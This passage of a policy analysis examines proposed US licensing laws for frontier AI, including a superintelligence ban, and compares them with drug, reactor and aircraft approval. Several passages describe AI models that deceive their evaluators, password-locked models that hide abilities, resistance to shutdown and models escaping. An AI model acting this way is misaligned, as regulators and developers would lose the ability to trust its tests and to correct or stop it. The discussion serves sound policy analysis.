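The most obvious objection is that developers would pay the people who judge them. Having the government assign auditors would weaken it a good deal, but would not solve the shortage of independent experts, which was also a problem for the 2023 Senate framework. Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' employees carry out some inspections because of such a shortage. Moving audits to private firms does not create more experts, though it may let employers pay them better.

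Lawsuits might make verifiers more careful, but *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the June draft would have given verifiers a liability shield. Few firms would agree to assess a risk of mass casualties without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But if the protection were full, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its license, which might happen only after a disaster.

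Another objection is that no public official would decide whether a particular model may be released. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a dangerous drug, Congress can summon the person responsible and ask for the evidence. After an accident under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could point to its verifier, the verifier could point to its license, and the Under Secretary could say that the government had approved only the verifier's methods. The objection is weaker against MONITOR, under which an approval would be on record, if officials did more than countersign the verifier's report.

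In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, enforceable standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for compulsory, independent audits. SAFE would meet both requests. FRONTIER would largely meet the second but not the first, because its regulator would write minimum requirements for what a safety framework must address, while the developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

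At least one leading developer was asking for weaker rules than FRONTIER's. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

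### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets under any of these bills. A verifier with three clients would know how three competitors train their models, and an employee who left to join a fourth developer could take some of that knowledge with them. Giving more people access to a model's weights also gives thieves more people to bribe or hack. A government evaluator under SAFE would have no competing clients, but might later take a job with a competitor.

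The July FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict compliance auditors more than licensed verifiers. Developers may stop a compliance auditor from copying documents, taking notes or removing anything from the building. Their restrictions on a licensed verifier must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. This division seems sensible because checking whether a company kept a promise requires less access than checking whether the promise was good enough. A verifier that could read test results only on a company's own screens would have trouble judging the quality of the tests.

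Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details before publishing an audit. The July text contradicts itself about what the government receives. One clause has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the compliance audit, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. A company that wanted to withhold information would cite the first clause, and the Under Secretary might have to go to court to see the redacted material.

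## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and permits to develop AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require permission to build an advanced model, rather than to release one as the MONITOR Act would, and it would prohibit some systems entirely. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. In March, Sanders had also sought a pause by proposing a moratorium on AI data centers.

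### A ban, a pause and a charter

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers systems that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and carry out the plan.

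The first definition seems to have narrowed during drafting. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the earlier wording might have covered a product already on sale. The later wording leaves more room for such products, but a court would still have to decide which tasks count, since a model might outperform most people on exam questions but not at running a business for a year.

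The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The ban would also apply to internal deployment.

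| System | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned permanently |
| A system with a precursor trait | Banned, including possession and internal use |
| A model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Paused at first; later legal for a company with a charter |
| Any other system | No charter needed |

The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had issued its rules. After that, a company would need a charter, a license covering the whole company, to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans to the department before development and get "final approval" before public deployment. The word "final" suggests that officials would also rule on the plans, but a requirement to submit plans does not by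 itself mean that a company must wait for a ruling.

The bill's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. Tarn, the imaginary developer, could have avoided coverage by S. 2938 by training its model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but it would need a charter under this bill. If Tarn already had the finished model when the bill became law, the trait ban would matter more than the pause. If officials decided that the model's skill with hospital software counted as an ability to hack, Tarn could not even keep the model on its own servers.

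### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The department would be part of the Cabinet, and a board of experts would advise it. According to the sponsors' summary, it would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials would almost certainly need access to models still in training and models a company uses only internally to do this. The power to supervise destruction goes well beyond anything in the other bills, because a company that loses its license normally keeps its product.

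The department would also need a way to keep its definition of advanced AI up to date. If only Congress could change the 10²⁵ figure, the law could fall behind the technology, as S. 2938 might. If the department could change it alone, it could extend the law to thousands of smaller companies without a vote in Congress, and people at those companies could face prison for work that had been legal the year before. Because the penalties are criminal, advance notice of any change would matter much more than under a law that only imposed fines.

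The condition for ending the pause gives the government a lot of control over its length. Few federal agencies fill every position, so "fully staffed" needs a numerical definition. A Congress opposed to AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, while a president who supported AI could appoint a secretary who hired quickly and wrote lenient rules, though the bans would remain.

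Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors compared this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

### Judging a system before it exists

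Before training, an official can judge only the company's plan, which might give the number of chips, the length of the run, the data and the security measures. A compute threshold works at this stage because the company chooses the amount of computing in advance. For example, a company with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The company would know before it started whether it needed a charter, and an inspector could check the calculation.

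The precursor traits are much harder to apply. Testers can discover an ability to deceive or hack only once a model is at least partly trained, and sometimes nobody planned for that ability. The best available evidence is usually the previous model: if it could do most of a junior researcher's work, a larger model trained the same way probably can too. Such forecasts are useful for abilities that improve gradually but nearly useless for those that appear suddenly. An official who refused every plan that might produce a listed trait would refuse almost every frontier training run, so a workable permit would have to state how much risk is acceptable.

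Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so companies would have to do part of this forecasting themselves. A person is reckless, roughly, when they know of a serious risk and ignore it without good reason. A research director who read an internal forecast that the next model would probably have a banned trait, and started training anyway, might go to prison. A director who had never asked for a forecast would have a better defense. Requiring a plan before development would reduce this incentive to stay ignorant if the plan had to include a forecast. But once officials had approved the plan, a prosecutor would struggle to argue that the company had been reckless, and the department would in effect have vouched for a model before it was built.

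A company might also discover partway through training that its model has a banned trait, which would mean it already possessed a banned system. If reporting this led to prosecution, the company would be better off not testing. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that some developers would get a chance to fix their models. The statute should explicitly guarantee that chance to anyone who reports promptly.

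### The sponsors' case

Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them "make these products even more advanced". The news site Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which acknowledged that their programs had escaped. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

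This reasoning is strongest for a system that could overpower humanity. Testing such a system before release is a poor safeguard, because someone has to build it first, and it might deceive the testers or escape. Anyone who thinks a developer could build it within a few years, and that nobody yet knows how to control it, has good reason to want the decision made before training. The 2023 arguments for development licenses, about theft and internal use, also support deciding before training, but they concern smaller dangers.

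Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. We can't tell from a few signatures how common these fears are inside the companies.

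### Whether the traits cover today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already built. It relies partly on the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The objection is stronger for some traits than for others.

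**AI research.** The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that leading laboratories made two disclosures in one September week about AI increasingly building its next version. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the rate doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier one, so AI made progress at least a third faster and perhaps twice as fast. A developer could argue that a third is not "greatly", and that automating research means automating all of it.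 But AI already does some research tasks without help, and a prosecutor could call that automation. Reason is probably right about this trait for the most advanced models.

**Hacking.** The sponsors say that current models can hack, and Mythos's skill at finding security flaws supports this claim. This trait would cover at least some existing models. A narrower definition could cover only models that can complete an attack by themselves, which GPT-5.6 did not do in OpenAI's browser tests.

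**Weapons.** Roll Call describes this trait as the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Whether a model has it depends on what officials compare the model with. Almost any chatbot gives some help to a person who knows no chemistry, but Romney's 2024 bill compares what someone could do with the model to what they could do without it, a test that would exclude most of today's AI.

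**Deceiving humans.** This is the broadest trait, and it supports Reason's objection better than the magazine's own examples. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request or bluff in a game, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover small, old models that have nothing to do with superintelligence. The sponsors presumably mean a model that misleads its developers about its own abilities or plans, and the law should specify that behavior.

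A coding agent that can edit the software around it might, on a loose reading, count as modifying its own "functions." If "functions" means the model's weights, whether a model qualifies depends mostly on the access its developer gives it, because a model cannot retrain itself without its weights and a supply of chips. The same model could then be legal in one company's computer system and illegal in another's.

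**Resisting shutdown.** The sixth trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since the sponsors named it as a dangerous capability in their summary and Common Dreams reported that the bill would ban systems that have it. A model that worked out how to disable a stop command should count, but not one that ignored a command once because of a software error. Officials would need tests to tell these apart.

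Sanders and Casar could reply that they meant to stop current frontier development and that the title refers to where it is heading. That answers the objection for AI research and hacking, where the danger they describe comes from the newest models. It doesn't work for deception, because a literal reading would outlaw a hospital chatbot that could tell a lie, yet Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The drafters could fix much of this by applying the traits only to models above a compute threshold and banning particular dangerous behaviors, although the ban would then miss any small model that was dangerous.

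### A permanent ban in one country

Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and still thinks so. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies only in the United States. Marcus could accept a pause of several years, until people understand much better how to regulate and control AI.

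The sponsors' argument supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If the reason not to build a system is that nobody can control it, that reason no longer applies once somebody shows they can. Congress could instead require a license with an extremely demanding standard, under which applicants must prove they can control the system. Supporters might prefer a flat ban because companies would constantly lobby to weaken such a standard, and because a mistaken approval could be irreversible. To lift a permanent ban, Congress would have to pass another law.

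A ban in one country might also let another take the lead. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not either was in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would begin in stages and last until developers could build superintelligence safely. It discusses how governments might locate and monitor existing AI chips, which could provide the sort of evidence each country would need to trust the others. Without that evidence, the effectiveness of the American pause would depend partly on how far behind foreign laboratories are and how quickly they could catch up.

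ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that the ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI, which it argued could speed up medicine and scientific research and lower prices for families. Developers could still work on smaller systems that had none of the banned traits, so the loss depends on how much of the benefit requires the largest models.

### Casar's narrower ban and the next Congress

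In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar told a podcast that the bill would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Casar said it would last "until we have better control", so it is closer to a pause than to the September bill's permanent ban.

The September bill would be a poor source for the definition of "recursive self-improvement", since according to Reason it uses the term only once and doesn't define it. A new bill would have to distinguish an engineer who uses AI to write training code from a company whose AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train the next model. Most cases will fall between these two, but this distinction is still easier to police than a list of traits, because an inspector can check who decided what and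 whether a person could have stopped it. The SAFE draft would approach the same problem by letting CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

The argument for requiring permission before training also supports a ban on self-improvement more strongly than it supports most items on the September list. A company could carry out the whole process internally and release nothing, so a law that applied only at release would not cover it.

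The September bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse in January if it doesn't. Even sympathetic groups were cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A narrower bill could win more votes, but it would normally still need 60 in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

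## What drug, nuclear and aviation licensing show

Supporters and opponents of AI licensing both cite existing agencies. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Graham pointed to reactor licensing and Marcus to drug approval. In May 2026, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett described a process in which companies would release models once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, rejected the idea in July, saying in an interview that "There will not be an FDA for AI" (summarized in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

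### Drugs: proof before sale

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not refuse within 60 days, the company could start selling, so the law worked more like a power to block than a modern license.

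The best-known success of drug licensing came under that law. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, had to review an application for Kevadon, a sedative better known as thalidomide. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The manufacturer kept sending what it considered proof of safety, and Kelsey kept asking for scientifically reliable evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects that affected thousands of babies, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The manufacturer never marketed thalidomide in the United States, but it had given samples to American doctors, and *Certified Safe* notes that the drug caused 17 abnormal births in the country. AI developers also give selected customers early access, and a license that controlled only public release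 would not cover any harm from that early access.

When the thalidomide application arrived, Kelsey had no way of knowing that the drug caused birth defects. She could refuse it because the evidence of safety was poor. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on an AI developer, since an official can stop a product without first discovering what is wrong with it. But Kelsey could also tell the company what kind of evidence would be acceptable, and an AI regulator who couldn't do that would be refusing models on suspicion.

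The near miss helped a stronger law pass, which President Kennedy signed on October 10, 1962, according to the FDA (2012). Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, as well as proving it was safe, and the FDA had 180 days to refuse it. Officials also reviewed the drugs introduced under the old law, and the FDA eventually judged roughly one in three of them ineffective. The review was still not quite complete in 1984, partly because companies fought the findings in court.

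That was a failure of the 1938 standard more than of the people applying it. Congress had told the FDA to check drugs for safety, so an ineffective drug could pass. The 2026 executive order on frontier models has a similar gap, since its classified tests measure only hacking ability.

A company studies a drug's dosing and toxicity before giving it to people. It then needs FDA permission for each phase of its clinical trials, which together involve thousands of patients. The FDA can take up to 30 days to review each request, and a phase can last from a few months to four years. After the third phase, the company usually applies for approval, and FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to decide. The trials can take a decade, so most of the delay comes from the company's own testing.

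AI developers work much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, and its successor, Astra, on September 3. A six-month review of GPT-5.6 that started on July 9 would have ended four months after Astra's release. An AI regulator could copy the FDA's rules about evidence, but it would have to complete its reviews faster.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends studying other features of the FDA's system. The FDA demands more tests for riskier and more novel products, works with companies from development onward, and has a legal right to see trial results and patient data. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points to the FDA's different "endpoints", the outcomes a trial has to measure. For example, a cancer trial might measure survival, while a headache trial might measure pain relief. An AI regulator could similarly ask for different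 evidence about a medical chatbot and a coding agent, though this is harder when one model does both jobs.

### Who pays the regulator

Drug companies pay a large share of the FDA's costs. Congress introduced these user fees in 1992, according to AI Now Institute's *I. The Food and Drug Administration*. By 2024, they supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA spent on the safety of medical products. *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI, with precautions against regulatory capture.

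The AI Now Institute (2024) argued that regulation can benefit an industry by stopping one reckless company from damaging everyone's reputation. It also called the revolving door between the FDA and industry an "endemic challenge" and said that relying on corporate fees to support testing raises ethical concerns. The fees give the FDA a reason to care about how applicants feel, though they don't show that it has approved bad drugs to please them. The pressure would be greater in AI because there are so few applicants. If five developers each paid a fifth of the licensing body's budget, it would lose 20% of its funding when one of them stopped applying.

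Established companies may have an advantage even if they haven't captured the regulator. *Certified Safe* cites research on product approval suggesting that companies with more products tend to get faster decisions and have to provide less evidence. This could happen without favoritism, because officials have reason to trust a company whose earlier evidence held up. Even so, a new AI company would wait longer for a license than OpenAI.

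### When approval works

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The passages that *Certified Safe* quotes and discusses list several conditions for approval to work well. Officials need trustworthy experimental results, and the number of companies must be manageable. Companies should also expect to return with new products, because a drug company that earns most of its money from recent drugs needs to keep the regulator's trust. Under these conditions, companies test more because the regulator demands more proof than they would demand of themselves.

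AI developers also depend on a stream of new products, so needing future approvals gives them a reason not to cheat. But a company may still cheat if it thinks it won't get caught. Volkswagen regularly needed approval for new cars, yet it fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out in August 2015, when an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. In AI, the reward for releasing one model first might also outweigh trouble with later applications.

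Carpenter and Ezell's main doubt is about evidence. They argue that AI is a poor fit for approval regulation, which belongs to a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that future harms will be no worse than past ones. Drug reviewers can draw on a century of injuries, but AI has a much shorter history, and the harms that worry people most have not happened.

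They treat some of the other obstacles as open empirical questions. One is the number of companies, which would probably be manageable if a law covered only the five or ten most advanced developers.

### Reactors: permission to build and to operate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors, whose worst failures could harm people who never chose to use them. That makes it the obvious comparison for people worried about an AI catastrophe. A company has traditionally needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. It can now also apply for both together, or ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has picked a site.

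*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, finds that work on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear methods. It discusses "affirmative safety", a proposal to make developers show that their activities keep certain risks below a set limit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* would borrow the nuclear requirement for built-in accident prevention. For AI, this might mean training a model on computers with no outside connection and blocking attempts to copy its weights. These measures would help during development, but a developer can't isolate a model from the internet while selling it to millions of people online.

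In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, the last meltdown at an American commercial reactor. The reactor had begun commercial operation three months earlier. A presidential commission concluded that the NRC had concentrated on licensing plants and paid too little attention to keeping them safe afterward. An AI licensing body could easily repeat that mistake, because developers would press it for decisions on new models, while it would receive only scattered incident reports about older ones.

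Reviews can be slow and expensive. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing an application to certify one design. It applied at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023.

Critics blame such reviews for the shortage of new American reactors. *Certified Safe* agrees that approval rules have held back nuclear power but calls the extent unclear, because overall electricity generation also stagnated. NuScale's experience supports both explanations. The company waited six years for its certification, but its first planned plant was cancelled in November 2023 because the expected price of its power had risen and too few utilities had signed up. Counting refusals is unlikely to settle the dispute, since a strict licensing system also discourages some companies from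 applying. For the same reason, it would be hard to measure how much an AI licensing law held companies back.

### The reactor reforms of 2026

The government has been trying to speed up reactor licensing. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, and on May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform its procedures. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported that the commission had proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules.

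Some of the changes reorder the work. Outsiders can challenge an application at a hearing, which in the past often took years. Under a rule the NRC finalized in October, a hearing will begin as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for argument, rather than after staff finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take about a year. The rule does not change the safety standards applicants must meet. An AI agency could easily do something similar by starting its review while a model is still in training.

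Another October rule lets applicants use data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). An AI developer might likewise submit test results from an earlier model. Identifying the differences would be harder than it is for reactors, though, because two AI models may have the same design and still behave differently for reasons nobody can identify.

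In November, the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes this as a way to meet the executive order's deadlines while keeping expert review. The change makes sense if many applications involve familiar designs. Frontier AI models are new almost by definition, so an AI regulator would save much less time this way. It is too early to tell whether the reforms will lead to more reactors or cause reviewers to miss problems.

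### Aircraft: certifying a design

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules. Congress did not require proof of drug safety until after the sulfanilamide deaths, so aviation is the more useful precedent for people who hope to regulate AI before a disaster. Even so, the government significantly raised aviation standards only after accidents such as the 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon.

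The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft, then separately approves the manufacturer to produce copies. According to *Certified Safe*, the agency and the company first agree on a "certification basis", a list of everything the design must do. Most items come from published rules and are very specific, such as a requirement that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger plane, had 32. The company proposes a way to check each item and tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. FAA staff inspect the evidence, repeat some tests, and have their own pilots fly the aircraft.

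*Certified Safe*, written in 2024, reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, but nobody blamed the airliner's design. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control account for much of this safety record, so the paper's death count can't show how much certification contributes. The count also leaves out foreign airlines flying FAA-certified planes.

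Two of those planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes. The MAX was an update of a plane from the 1960s, so Boeing had applied to amend an existing certificate instead of seeking a new one.

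The FAA had about 1,400 people in its certification service and relied on selected Boeing employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. These employees knew the plane far better than most officials did, but Boeing paid their salaries. In 2020, the House Transportation Committee concluded after an investigation that the arrangement created conflicts of interest and that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA.

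The agency also had trouble learning the truth from the rest of the company. *Certified Safe* reports that Boeing persuaded the agency to waive a certification requirement in 2014 and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a federal charge of conspiracy to commit fraud.

Delegation was not the only cause, and it had worked for decades on other planes. Delegation is risky when an employee who reports a problem would delay a product that the company badly needs, as would happen at an AI developer racing a competitor. An AI regulator would also be more tempted than the FAA to delegate, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. The licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act would at least not be employees of the companies they audit.

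### Salvador's scheme for AI

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador adapts the FAA's process to frontier models. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the Energy Department would take each model through five stages.

1. While planning a model, the company consults the agency and reports how much computing it intends to use. Most projects below 10²⁶ operations need go no further.
2. The company predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training, with a margin of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks the predictions and the security measures before authorizing the run.
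3. During training, the company compares saved versions of the model with its predictions. Meanwhile, the agency writes the certification basis, and the company plans an experiment for each requirement.
4. The company runs the experiments and argues that the model meets every requirement. Officials get full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests, and may add secret tests of their own.
5. After approval, the company reports incidents and keeps testing the model as people find new ways to use it. Any deployment that the approval does not authorize is illegal.

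The predictions are the most original part. Suppose Tarn predicts that halfway through training, its model will find 15 to 25 percent of the flaws in a set of test programs, and the model finds 60 percent. Tarn would have to revise its forecasts and probably tighten its security, and in an extreme case the board could pause the run. Comparing predictions with results would give officials some evidence of whether a company understands what it is building. Salvador recommends using such predictions in other kinds of regulation too, and Congress could require them without creating a license.

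Salvador is frank about the difficulties, grading 12 practical obstacles by how much they threaten the scheme. Three seem manageable, including the burden on small companies. Salvador could not judge four others, such as whether the agency could hire enough experts. The remaining five are "deep", meaning that the scheme will fail without much more work:

- writing a list of requirements that covers every serious danger
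- finding tests that show whether a model meets each requirement
- catching companies that use an unapproved model, especially internally
- keeping the compute threshold up to date
- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead

The first two matter most, because the rest of the scheme depends on them. The FAA can require a lamp to stay lit for ten minutes because anyone can time it. Tarn's certification basis might require that no customer can use its model to attack a hospital, and no experiment can establish that. Salvador proposes starting with broader principles and letting companies argue their case from several kinds of evidence. That is reasonable, but it replaces a checklist with judgment, which would make the result harder for applicants to predict.

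Salvador also suggests easing the shortage of experts by having trusted developers supply automated tests and do more of the routine work. That would repeat part of the arrangement at Boeing. Rerunning a random or secret sample of the tests, as proposed, would be a partial safeguard if the agency keeps enough skilled people to do it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Drug | Reactor | Aircraft | Frontier model |
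|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after approval | The formula stays the same | Slow, at a known site | New copies follow the approved design | Developers retrain it; customers connect it to new tools |
| Ways it can fail | Mostly known from past drugs | Known, such as loss of cooling | Mostly known from past accidents | Partly unknown, and attackers look for more |
| What tests measure | Patients' health | Temperature, pressure, radiation | Strength, climb, control | Answers and actions in trial tasks |
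| What copying takes | A factory | Years of construction | A factory | Copying a file |

Drug licensing relies on a stable product. A trial remains informative because next year's pill has the same formula. If Tarn retrains its model to fix one problem, it may cause another, and Salvador would have Tarn repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, if someone builds software that lets it work for longer or use new tools. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a new purpose, but new uses are far more common with general-purpose software.

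FAA rules require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. Someone could write that rule because the danger is easy to imagine. With AI, a list of dangers may leave out the important one, or several safeguards may fail together. Tests can also mislead, because an AI model, unlike an airplane wing, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password, and in some experiments chatbots have deceived the people evaluating them.

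A drug trial can measure a defined endpoint, such as liver failure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A million patients might still include nearly 1,000 cases, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. If 3,000 ordinary requests fail to get past Tarn's safeguards, the same arithmetic applies, but only to ordinary requests. An attacker will keep trying unusual ones and can share a successful method with thousands of other people.

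The risk of rare catastrophes is even harder to assess. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch to 0.0001. Under that limit, an accident that would kill 20,000 people could have at most a 1 in 200 million chance of happening. Rocket engineers can estimate such odds from the failure rates of parts and the number of people near the flight path. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model, and nobody can measure such a small probability by releasing a model hundreds of millions of times.

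An AI regulator could use a less exact standard, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it would have to say what that meant. After the restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release."

**Ease of copying.** A thief who stole an aircraft design would still need a factory to build the plane, but a stolen AI model needs only computers to run it, so Salvador wants officials to certify the security of data centers before training begins. Copying also makes recalls harder. In 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous sulfanilamide, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. They could not have done that if every customer had been able to copy the drug for free, as people can with published weights. A model that runs only on its developer's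 servers, however, is much easier to recall than a drug. When Commerce restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic turned both off the same night.

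## Which AI systems would need a license

An AI licensing body would often have trouble telling which models need a license, because a model that needs one and a model that doesn't may both be files of numbers used to answer the same questions. The NRC and the FAA seldom have this trouble with reactors and airplanes. Congress would have to write a test for which models are covered. Proposals since 2023 have used five kinds, based on the computing used in training, the model's capabilities, the developer's size, the model's uses, or an official's decision to designate the model.

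A coverage test has to establish early whether a model needs a license. If Tarn learned a week before launch that its model needed one, it would have to cancel the launch or break the law. Any test will also make mistakes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that people differ over whether they can better tolerate burdening a harmless company or overlooking a dangerous one. Burdening a harmless company does more damage under a licensing law than under a filing requirement.

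### Training compute

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. For large language models, the usual estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to correct the model.

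Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, far below that threshold. This is also below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above.

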